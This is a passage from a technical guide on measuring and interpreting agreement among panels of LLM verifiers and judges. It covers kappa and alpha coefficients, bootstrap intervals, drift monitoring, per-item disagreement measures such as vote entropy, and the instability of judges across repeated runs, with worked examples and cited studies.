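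Rhodes argues that the disagreement is a defect rather than appropriate humility about hard cases, partly because the models gave confident, opposite labels instead of hedging. This argument is weak because the instructions did not allow hedging. If all four models treated both labels as reasonable for a borderline predicate but broke the tie differently, they would still have given opposite labels.

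Most of the paper's other evidence also fits this explanation. When Rhodes reworded predicates using fixed templates that preserved their meaning, GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of the contested predicates and 7% of the unanimous ones. For Opus, the figures were 33% and 5%, while Llama was no less stable on contested predicates than on the others. A model that has to break a tie could easily break it differently when the wording changes. Running the same predicates with a third option, defined as "both labels are reasonable", would help separate the two explanations.

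## Reading the agreement of a whole batch

A team that gets a low coefficient for a batch has to work out why. The criterion may be unclear, as it partly was in Rhodes's test, where a stricter rubric raised kappa. One verifier may be faulty, for example because its prompt was cut short or its provider changed the model. The mix of items may also have changed so that one verdict became rare, which lowers kappa and alpha. In a small batch, the low value may be due to chance.

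The coefficient can't show which items need attention, because different sets of votes can produce the same value. Suppose four verifiers judge 400 items and return as many passes as fails. If they are unanimous on 200 items and split three to one on the other 200, 75% of pairs match and Fleiss' kappa is 0.50. If they are unanimous on 250 and tie on 150, both figures are the same. A team that wants a human to settle every tie would send no items in the first case and 150 in the second.

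A pooled coefficient can also hide an unclear criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with an easy criterion, which applies to 80% of items and has a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one, which applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. The two kappas average 0.55, but they put the kappa for all the verdicts pooled at about 0.85. If both raters use the labels at the stated rates, the pooled kappa is 0.89.

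Pooling raises kappa here because one criterion applies often and the other rarely, and pooled kappa counts the agreement that results from this difference as agreement beyond chance. Two verifiers that ignored the items and answered at random at those rates would have a kappa of zero on each criterion but a pooled kappa of 0.58. A team with several criteria should therefore calculate agreement for each one separately.

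### Sampling error

Another batch from the same source would give a somewhat different coefficient. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true value for 95% of batches. The true value is the coefficient the panel would have on an unlimited supply of such items.

The bootstrap estimates the range by resampling the batch itself. For a batch of 200 items, it works as follows:

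1. Draw 200 items at random from the batch, putting each one back before the next draw. Keep all the verdicts on an item together. Some items will appear several times and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Calculate the coefficient for this new set, including its expected agreement.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times or more.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining values span the 95% interval.

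Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested this method on simulated ratings with known true agreement between 0.40 and 0.93. Their 81 scenarios combined 50, 100 or 200 items with three, five or ten raters, two, three or five categories, and low, moderate or high agreement. They generated 1,000 data sets for each scenario and resampled each one 1,000 times. The bootstrap intervals for Fleiss' kappa and for alpha contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The intervals performed best with 200 items, and less well with three raters than with five or ten.

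An older formula for Fleiss' kappa produced confidence intervals that were too narrow in most scenarios, and increasing the sample to as many as 1,000 items did not fix this. Its standard error is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. Gwet (2021), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, argues that researchers systematically misuse it, and notes that SPSS and the R package "rel" implement it. In Zapf and colleagues' own data, four pathologists rated 50 breast cancer biopsies, and kappa for one marker was 0.77. The older formula gave an interval of 0.68 to 0.87, while the bootstrap gave 0.58 to 0.90.

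*Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* (Moss, 2024) derives better formulas for large-sample intervals, which apply to a broad family of coefficients. The formulas assume that items are independent and that every rater rates every item. For small samples, Moss recommends calculating the interval on a transformed scale.

The bootstrap method in software for alpha also needs checking. Widely used SAS and SPSS macros implement Krippendorff's own bootstrap, which draws from the pooled pairs of verdicts instead of from whole items and keeps expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tested it with 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

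Zapf and colleagues also removed ratings completely at random. With half of the ratings gone, the bootstrap intervals for alpha still contained the true value in 94% to 95% of data sets. The intervals for Fleiss' kappa, which they calculated after deleting incomplete items, contained it in only 13% to 41%. They attribute this to bias from deletion, but de Raadt and colleagues found almost no such bias with two raters. The number of raters probably explains the difference, because with half of the ratings missing, about three of 100 items stay complete with five raters, and usually none do with ten.

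The simulations did not include very unequal categories, where alpha can depend heavily on a few items. Among the ten claims, claim 7 is the only one that all four verifiers marked as a fail, and without it alpha drops from 0.43 to 0.22. About 35% of bootstrap samples of ten claims would leave it out. Alpha is similarly sensitive in a batch of 200 items with only three or four clear fails, so the number of fails should appear beside the interval.

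### When one item carries several verdicts

Many teams have each verifier grade an item on several criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that resampling individual verdicts then understates the error, because one misreading of an answer can affect its grades on every criterion. Verdicts on the same item therefore carry less information than the same number on different items.

Suppose two verifiers grade 200 answers on five criteria each and match on 80% of the 1,000 pairs of verdicts. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be 80% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. If matches on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the margin grows to 3.7 points. Resampling whole answers, with all their verdicts, accounts for this correlation automatically. If the answers also come in groups, such as 20 answers to each of ten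 questions, a team that wants to generalise to new questions should resample whole questions.

### An interval for 200 items

Suppose a panel of four judges a batch of 200 items and returns 780 verdicts, with each of the ten claims' vote patterns occurring 20 times. Alpha is 0.42, slightly lower than for the ten claims because the finite-sample correction now has almost no effect. A large-sample approximation that treats each item's verdicts as one unit gives a standard error of 0.043 and a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.50. A bootstrap over items should give nearly the same range.

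This interval assumes that the items are independent draws from the stream of work the team cares about. Near-duplicate items would make it too narrow. It also assumes that the panel, prompts and treatment of undecidable verdicts stay fixed, and that the 20 timeouts are random. It doesn't cover how agreement would change if a verifier were replaced.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items. For the ten claims alone, the same approximation gives a standard error of about 0.2, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no agreement to very good agreement. A margin of ±0.05 would require about 570 items.

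### Verbal labels and cut-offs

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word. The most common labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called their divisions arbitrary but useful for discussion. *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity*, which applies them to Fleiss' kappa, lists the bands:

| Coefficient | Label |
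|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha for content analysis, set a stricter standard. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures are also conventions, and he says the level a study needs depends on how serious the consequences of drawing wrong conclusions from it would be.

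In *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, Gwet objects that fixed labels ignore sampling error. In his simulations, the usual procedure could label agreement "Excellent" when the ratings were random. He adds that every published scale he knows of classes a coefficient of 0.50 as moderate, although 0.50 can't be distinguished from zero with ten items, two raters and two categories.

His alternative uses the coefficient and its standard error to estimate the probability that the true value lies in each band. Starting from the top band, the analyst adds up these probabilities and assigns the first label at which the total exceeds 95%. In a worked example, Gwet rates an AC1 of 0.775, with a standard error of 0.143, as only "moderate". The probability that the true value is above 0.60 is just under 90%, which is too low for "substantial", but the probability that it is above 0.40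 is over 99%.

Under this rule, agreement in the 200-item batch is "fair", although its alpha of 0.42 falls in the "moderate" band. Agreement on the ten claims is only "slight", even though the pattern of votes is the same. The rule prevents overconfidence, but it makes the label depend on the size of the batch as well as on how well the panel agrees. A confidence interval separates these two factors, so it is more useful than either kind of label.

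The rule also doesn't make labels comparable between coefficients, since the worked example applies Landis and Koch's bands for kappa to AC1. If sampling error is ignored, agreement on the ten claims is fair by Fleiss' kappa (0.39), moderate by alpha (0.43) and substantial by AC1 (0.63). Recoding undecidable verdicts as fails lowers alpha to 0.37, which changes its label from moderate to fair even though the verifiers' votes are the same.

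A cut-off also becomes harder to meet as one label becomes rarer. With two labels, an alpha of 0.80 requires verifiers to agree on 90% of verdict pairs when passes and fails are equally common, but on 98% when only 5% of verdicts are fails. A team that sets a cut-off on a balanced test set and then applies it to mostly sound work may reject a panel that has not got worse.

A cut-off is easier to defend if it comes from the team's own batches. The team could record alpha, with its interval, on a batch where people have checked the panel's verdicts and found them good enough. That value can serve as a baseline for later batches with the same criterion, panel and treatment of undecidable verdicts, and about the same share of fails, though it does not rule out mistakes that the verifiers share.

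### Following agreement over time

To compare batches over time, a team has to use the same coefficient, the same panel and the same handling of missing and undecidable verdicts. It should also record the exact model versions and prompts. When it replaces a verifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same batch to measure how much of the change in agreement comes from the replacement.

The team should plot observed agreement, the share of each verdict and the undecidable rate on the same chart as the coefficient, ideally with the rates broken down by verifier. It should also add a fixed set of reference items to each batch and analyse them separately. Since these items never change, a shift in their verdicts must come from the verifiers or from the pipeline that runs them.

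In this example, four verifiers make independent errors and return only pass or fail. At the start, each is right on 90% of items, and 20% of the incoming items are faulty. Half of the reference items are faulty. The table gives the expected values after three changes.

| | Fails, incoming | Agreement, incoming | Kappa, incoming | Agreement, reference | Kappa, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
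| At the start | 26% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Only 5% of incoming items are faulty | 14% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Incoming items are harder, and accuracy on them falls to 80% | 32% | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| One verifier's accuracy falls to 70% | 29% | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Kappa can drop to about 0.25 because faulty items have become rarer or because the items have become harder. Of these two changes, only harder items lower observed agreement, so it can be used to tell them apart. If a verifier gets worse, agreement falls on the reference items as well as on the batch.

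The reference set needs enough faulty and undecidable items to show a change in how verifiers treat them. The team doesn't have to know the right verdicts, although knowing them would also let it track each verifier's accuracy. Before relying on the set, the team should run it several times in the first week, because many models give slightly different answers on each run. It should also check that its software requests new verdicts each time, because stored ones would hide any drift.

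Small movements in the weekly figure are usually noise. With the standard error of 0.043 calculated above, the difference between two independent batches of 200 has a standard error of 0.061, so alpha could move by 0.12 from one week to the next without any real change. A team that compares each week with the last and ignores changes smaller than 0.12 would still get two or three false alarms a year. A drop that lasts for several weeks, or that also appears on the reference items, deserves more attention than a single low value.

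### Finding the cause of a low value

Once a team has ruled out noise and a change in the items, it can compare the verifiers two at a time. If every pair agrees poorly, the criterion is probably unclear or the items are hard. If one verifier agrees poorly with all the others, the team should look at that verifier.

Recalculating the coefficient with each verifier left out in turn gives a quick summary. For the ten claims, the table assigns votes to verifiers as in the calculation of Conger's kappa, where verifier A was the strictest.

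| Verifier left out | Matching pairs | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 57 | 0.43 |
| A | 24 of 28 | 0.62 |
| B | 19 of 28 | 0.29 |
| C | 19 of 28 | 0.34 |
| D | 22 of 30 | 0.51 |

Alpha rises most when verifier A is left out. No other verifier shared A's verdict on claims 5, 8 and 10. A may be too strict, or it may have detected problems that the others missed. Ten claims are too few for a firm conclusion, but the team now knows which three to read first.

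Leaving out one verifier at a time can miss a split of the panel into two camps. Suppose A and B match on 90% of items, C and D also match on 90%, and every other pair matches on 60%. The average pairwise agreement is 70% and does not change whichever verifier is left out, so the split shows up only in the table of pairs.

In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) give a real example of one rater differing from the others. They tested LLMs that judge whether evidence supports a health claim and write a short evidence passage. Two master's students in biotechnology (H1 and H2) and two LLM judges (L1 and L2) then rated 100 of the outputs. The LLM judges were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. All four answered yes, no or uncertain to whether the system's verdict was correct, and also rated the evidence, its usefulness and any safety concern.

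On whether the verdict was correct, alpha for the four raters was only 0.105. The pairwise figures show where much of the disagreement lay.

| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 69% | 0.27 |
| H1 and L1 | 62% | 0.22 |
| H2 and L1 | 80% | 0.56 |
| H1 and L2 | 15% | 0.05 |
| H2 and L2 | 21% | 0.10 |
| L1 and L2 | 31% | 0.15 |

L2 hardly ever matched anyone. The published pairwise figures are enough to recalculate average agreement with each rater left out, for all four questions:

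| Rater left out | Verdict correct | Evidence support | Usefulness | Safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| H1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| H2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| L1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| L2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Leaving out L2 raises agreement on verdicts from 0.46 to 0.70 but slightly lowers agreement on usefulness and safety. L2 therefore differed from the other raters mainly on verdicts, so replacing the model altogether would be a poor response. On evidence support, no pair of raters matched on more than 56% of items. This looks more like a hard or unclear criterion than a problem with one rater, since raters had to choose among five options that included both "unsupported" and "unclear".

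H1 and H2 agreed on 69% of items with a kappa of 0.265, which implies that they would match on 58% of items by chance. This is possible only if H1 gave one answer at least 58% of the time. Chance agreement between H1 and L2 is just 11%, so L2 can have given that answer on at most 18% of items. L2 must therefore have used the labels very differently from H1, which suggests that its verdicts went wrong through more than random slips on individual items.

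The common answer was probably "no", because the students rated the system's verdict correct on only 13 of the 69 items where they agreed. If they agreed on "no" for the other 56, L2's figures imply that it answered "uncertain" on at least 40% of the 69. L2 may have required much stronger evidence for a definite answer, which a clearer definition of "uncertain" might fix. A fault in how the software recorded L2's answers could also produce this pattern, so the first step would be to read some of those answers.

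Removing L2 would not make the panel reliable. Conger's kappa, recalculated from the pairwise figures, rises from 0.18 to 0.35 without L2, and the kappa between the two students was only 0.27. Deka and Singh deliberately included many difficult outputs, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher.

These comparisons can show which rater differs from the rest, but not whether it is wrong. In this study, each claim has a reference label that the raters did not see. Checking every rater's answers against those labels would show whether L2 or the majority was mistaken.

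## Disagreement on a single item

A reviewer can decide which claims to open first by ranking them on a measure of disagreement, calculated for each claim from its row of the ratings table. Four such measures are common. As before, an item has m verdicts, of which p are passes, f are fails and u are undecidable.

Non-unanimity is 1 if any two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise.

The majority margin is the difference between the number of verdicts with the most common label and the number with the second most common, divided by m. It is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for a tie, so a low margin means high disagreement.

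The share of disagreeing pairs is one minus the share of matching pairs used earlier for observed agreement:

1 − [p(p − 1) + f(f − 1) + u(u − 1)] / [m(m − 1)].

Vote entropy measures how evenly the votes spread over the labels:

−Σ (v/m) × log₂(v/m),

where v is the number of verdicts with a given label and the sum runs over the labels that appear. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit. For claim 5, the entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.81 bits.

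| Claim | Pass–fail–undecidable | Unanimous | Margin | Disagreeing pairs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4–0–0 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3–1–0 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 2–2–0 | No | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0–4–0 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3–0–1 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1–0–3 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2–1–0, one missing | No | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

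Vote entropy became popular as a way to choose training data. In *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, Engelson and Dagan trained a program to label words by part of speech. They had several versions of the program tag each sentence and asked people to label only the sentences on which the versions disagreed. The program reached 92.6% accuracy with 18,000 to 25,000 hand-labelled ambiguous words, compared with 98,000 when people labelled everything. Selecting a sentence whenever two versions disagreed worked about as well as the rules based on entropy. This is some evidence that the choice of measure matters little, although picking useful training examples is a different task from finding wrong verdicts.

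### How a timeout changes the score

Claims 5 and 10 each have one dissenter, and the votes differ only in that a verifier timed out on claim 10. As a result, the entropy is 0.81 bits for claim 5 and 0.92 bits for claim 10. If a team escalates items above 0.9 bits, a human will see claim 10 and the tied claim 6, but not claim 5.

A higher score for claim 10 is defensible in itself, since one dissenter among three is a larger share than one among four. Claim 10 would have been at least as divided as claim 5 whatever the missing verifier had answered. Its entropy would have been 0.81 bits with another pass, 1.00 with a fail and 1.50 with an undecidable verdict.

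A timeout can move an item across the cut-off even when no verifier has changed its verdict. Claim 5's entropy would have risen to 0.92 bits, sending the claim to a human, if one of its three passes had been lost, and would have dropped to 0 if the fail had been lost. The bounds used earlier for alpha also guard against this by showing whether any possible value of the missing verdict would move the item across the cut-off.

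### Dividing by a maximum

Analysts often divide entropy by a maximum so that scores run from 0 to 1, but they use different maximums. Engelson and Dagan divide by the logarithm of the number of voters. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011), a fuller account of the same approach, divides by the logarithm of whichever is smaller, the number of voters or the number of labels. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) defines vote entropy without a divisor.

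Another option is to divide by the highest value that a panel of a given size can reach. With three labels, four verdicts are most divided when they split 2–1–1, which gives 1.50 bits and disagreement in five of the six pairs. Three verdicts can split evenly, which gives 1.58 bits and disagreement in every pair.

| Measure | Claim 5 (3–1) | Claim 6 (2–2) | Claim 10 (2–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in bits | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
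| Entropy divided by log of number of verdicts | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Entropy divided by log of verdicts or labels, whichever is fewer | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Entropy divided by highest reachable value | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Share of disagreeing pairs | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Disagreeing pairs divided by highest reachable share | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of verdicts ranks claim 10 above the tied vote on claim 6. This divisor makes sense when there are many more labels than voters, so that every voter could choose a different one. Four verifiers can't all choose different labels when there are only three, so their scores come out too low compared with those of three verifiers.

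*Committee-Based Sample Selection* states that its normalised entropy is 1 when all members disagree. With three labels, however, the highest possible score is 0.95 for a panel of four and 0.96 for a panel of five, so neither panel can reach a cut-off of 0.97.

Claims 6 and 10 have the same share of disagreeing pairs, but dividing by the highest reachable share gives 0.80 for claim 6 and 0.67 for claim 10. This difference depends on counting undecidable as an available label. If the verifiers could only pass or fail an item, the highest reachable share would be 0.67 for both three and four verdicts, and both claims would score 1.00.

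Some analysts use Gini impurity, 1 − Σ(v/m)², instead of the share of disagreeing pairs. It equals that share multiplied by (m − 1)/m, because it also pairs each verdict with itself. Its maximum for three labels is two thirds, but the share of disagreeing pairs can be higher, so dividing that share by two thirds can give scores above 1, such as 1.25 for a 2–1–1 vote.

None of these divisors changes the order of items that have the same number of verdicts, so if every item has four verdicts, the team can skip normalisation. If the number varies, dividing by the highest reachable value is the most defensible choice, but the score should still appear beside the number of verdicts, because a 2–1 vote is weaker evidence than a 4–2 vote whichever divisor is used.

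### How few values a small panel can produce

A small panel can produce only a few values of each measure, even though the measures look continuous. With three labels, and ignoring which label is which, a panel of three can split in three ways, a panel of four in four, and a panel of five in five. The table lists every split except unanimity.

| Verdicts | Split | Disagreeing pairs | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
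|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1–1–1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 3–1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2–2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 2–1–1 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3–1–1 | 0.70 | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2–2–1 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0 |

With four verdicts on every item, entropy cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.95 select the same items, so tuning the cut-off to two decimal places is pointless.

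For a fixed panel of up to five verifiers, entropy and the share of disagreeing pairs also rank the splits in the same order, so a team can use whichever it finds easier to explain. Their rankings can differ in larger panels. Among seven verdicts, a 4–3 vote has more disagreeing pairs than a 5–1–1 vote but lower entropy. The margin can rank splits differently from both measures even in a panel of four, where it treats a 2–2 tie as more divided than a 2–1–1 vote. It suits a team that mainly wants to know how secure the winning verdict is.

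Another problem with non-unanimity is that it depends on panel size. As with Rhodes's contested rates, adding a verifier can raise the number of non-unanimous items but never lower it. Suppose each verifier independently gives the wrong one of two labels on 5% of items. The panel will then split on 14% of items with three verifiers, 19% with four, 23% with five and 40% with ten, while the expected share of disagreeing pairs stays at 9.5%.

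For this reason, Rhodes describes the contested rates as conservative lower bounds. This is correct for the number of items on which some model dissents, but not necessarily for the number of unclear items, because adding a careless model also raises the rate.

### Why entropy from a few votes is too low

An item's votes are a small sample of the verdicts that similar verifiers might have returned. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy calculated directly from a sample is too low on average. The shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where K is the number of possible labels and N is the sample size. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

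With so few votes, the error is large. Suppose each verifier passes an item with probability one half. The true entropy is 1 bit, but the average estimate is only 0.78 bits from four votes and 0.69 from three. This is partly because four votes are unanimous one time in eight, which gives an entropy of 0. The share of disagreeing pairs doesn't have this bias, since its average with either three or four votes is 0.50, the probability that two further verdicts would differ.

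The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (K − 1)/(2N) to the calculated entropy, where K is the number of distinct labels that appeared in the sample and N is the sample size (*Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, 2008). *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) draws five answers from a model at each step of its reasoning and notes that the correction doesn't affect the difference in entropy between two steps with the same number of distinct answers.

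The correction works less well when verdicts are missing, because N also varies. It raises claim 5 from 0.81 to 0.99 bits and claim 10 from 0.92 to 1.16, which widens the gap that the timeout created. It also lifts claim 5 above the 0.9 cut-off. Unanimous claims stay at 0 because they have only one label, although a unanimous vote of four is weak evidence that a fifth verifier would agree.

Another option is to add imaginary votes, but according to *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, a poor choice of these can give a worse estimate than no correction. Adding one vote for each of the three labels would give claim 1 an entropy of 1.15 bits and claim 6 an entropy of 1.45 bits, which would hide most of the difference between unanimity and a tie. The share of disagreeing pairs is the better default for panels of this size.

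Its direct interpretation also helps when the panel consists of people. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people which parts of documents should be blacked out for privacy. Participants matched the reference labels 89.4% of the time on information that must always be redacted and 94.1% on safe text, but only 47.7% on information whose sensitivity depends on context. If these are averages over passages, two participants would differ on at most about 19%, 11% and 50% of passages in the three categories. A high value on a context-dependent passage may be due more to the passage than to the people who judged it.

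### What one number hides

Claims 5, 8 and 9 have the same entropy, margin and share of disagreeing pairs, but they need different responses. On claim 5, three verifiers pass the claim and one rejects it, so someone has to find out who is right. On claim 8, three verifiers pass the claim and one can't settle it. On claim 9, most of the panel can't settle the claim, and the only pass may be a guess.

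These measures fail even more clearly on a claim that all four verifiers call undecidable. Its entropy is 0, its margin is 1 and none of its pairs disagree, so it gets the same scores as claim 1. A rule that escalates only disagreement would never send it to a human, even though no verifier reached an answer.

The reason is visible in the count of disagreeing pairs, which is the sum of two parts:

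p × f + u × (p + f).

The first part counts pairs of one pass and one fail, and the second counts pairs of one undecidable verdict and one pass or fail. Claim 5 has three pairs of the first kind, and claims 8 and 9 each have three of the second. Two undecidable verdicts count as a match, so a unanimous undecidable vote adds nothing to either part.

It is better to report the parts separately. Conflict is the share of disagreeing pairs among the pass and fail verdicts alone:

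conflict = 2 × p × f / [(p + f)(p + f − 1)].

The number of usable votes is m, and the undecidable share is u/m. The table gives all three for the ten claims, plus an invented eleventh claim that every verifier found undecidable.

| Claim | Entropy (bits) | Conflict | Undecidable share | Usable votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
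| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.81 | Not defined | 0.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 (invented) | 0 | Not defined | 1.00 | 4 |

Conflict is undefined for claim 9 because its only pass has no other pass or fail to compare with. Software should leave that cell empty, because a zero would suggest that verifiers had agreed. Conflict can also be based on very few votes. An item with one pass, one fail and two undecidable verdicts has a conflict of 1.00, which comes from a single pair.

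When verdicts conflict, the remedy is to check the verifiers' reasoning. When the undecidable share is high, it is to gather more evidence or clarify the criterion, and when few votes are usable, it is to repeat the failed calls. A reader who has these figures and knows whether passes or fails are more numerous can work out the original counts. For a panel of four, a team could print those counts instead, but the separate figures are easier to sort and to use in a rule.

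*Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of fact-checking by a panel of three LLM judges, similarly separates directional verdicts (the evidence supports or refutes the claim) from non-directional ones (the evidence is conflicting or insufficient). It reports that judges under-use the non-directional verdicts. If that holds more widely, the undecidable share will tend to understate how many items the panel can't settle.

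The study's panel takes a majority vote and breaks ties in favour of "conflicting". If the tie-break covers three-way splits, a panel that returned "supports", "refutes" and "insufficient" would get the same final label as one whose judges all found the evidence contradictory. Contradictory evidence and a divided panel are different problems, so the vote counts should be kept with the final label.

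### When a verifier disagrees with itself

Many models give different verdicts when an operator sends the same prompt twice, because they choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The discussion so far has assumed one fixed verdict per verifier on each item, but a 3–1 vote may reflect either a real difference between verifiers or random variation in one verifier's output.

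In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, changed their verdicts when judging the same question repeatedly. Each judge compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, at the default temperature of 1, and chose A, B or a tie each time. The flip rate is the share of runs on a question that did not return the judge's most common verdict.

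The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in some questions. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%, while the question-by-question results show no flips on 11 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini. (The paper's summary gives 8 and 10.) The highest flip rate was 56%. A judge choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would have a flip rate of about 67%, though Yagubyan calls the 56% rate worse than a coin flip.

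The paper also takes the average to mean that one in seven evaluations would change on a second run. This estimate is too low, because the first run may have given the minority verdict. The chance that two runs differ is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, and the published flip rates imply that this share was at least 18% for both judges.

These rates probably overstate the instability of a verifier that gives a pass or fail on ordinary work. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers close in quality, and both averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would appear to flip.

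Setting the temperature to 0, which removes the deliberate randomness, cut the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Repeating the same prompt can't show whether a verdict depends on the prompt's wording. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but the second prompt also asked the judge to think step by step, so the two versions were not quite equivalent.

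*Rating Roulette* found low self-agreement in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. Each model judged the same items three times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The study calculated alpha by treating the three runs as three raters.

| Judge | Alpha with itself, summaries | Alpha with itself, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
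| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The judges decided whether each summary was consistent with its source. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the study counted all mismatches equally for summaries but gave partial credit on MT-Bench when one run chose a winner and another chose a tie.

On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. If the remaining cases all split two to one, any two runs matched 74% of the time on average. Both figures describe the same behaviour, but the first would fall with more runs. Alpha is based on pairs, so adding runs doesn't lower it in this way, which fits the study's observation that using up to ten runs made no significant difference to self-agreement.

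### Separating noise from real differences

With repeat runs, an analyst can split the disagreement on an item into two parts. If verifier g passes the item on a share π(g) of its runs, two of its runs differ with probability 2 × π(g) × [1 − π(g)]. The average of this over the verifiers is the disagreement within verifiers. For one run each from two different verifiers, the average probability of a mismatch is

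disagreement between verifiers = disagreement within verifiers + average of [π(g) − π(h)]²,

where the last average covers all pairs of verifiers g and h. The squared term is the part that comes from real differences in how they judge the item. With three labels, it becomes half the sum of the squared differences in the rates of pass, fail and undecidable.

The next table applies this to three invented items. Any of them could produce a 2–2 vote when each verifier runs once.

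| Long-run pass rates of A, B, C and D | Two runs of one verifier differ | Two different verifiers differ | Part due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 30%, 30% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

On the first item, the verifiers split consistently into two groups, and more runs would not change the split. On the second, the verifiers do not differ from one another, and their verdicts are equally uncertain.

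Noise and real differences often occur on the same items. In Yagubyan's data, the two judges' majority verdicts differed on seven of the 29 questions. On those seven, the mean flip rate was 29% for GPT-4o-mini and 25% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 8% and 10% on the other 22. A split between two verifiers therefore suggests that each may also be unstable on that item.

Yagubyan also splits the variance of the judges' 1-to-10 scores. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% and variation between runs for 44.7%. The share from variation between runs is high partly because nearly all the answers were good. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points. If the quality of the answers had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up only 8% of the variance.

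### Using repeat runs

Taking the majority of several runs reduces noise. In *Rating Roulette*, the majority of three runs improved balanced accuracy on the summaries (the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent ones) by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. In Yagubyan's study, a single run matched the judge's own 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Agreement reached 90% with about three runs and 95% with 11. The less stable half of the questions required 15 runs for 90% and, according to the paper's table, more than 50 for 95%, although the abstract gives 15 for 95%. Yagubyan's percentages measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

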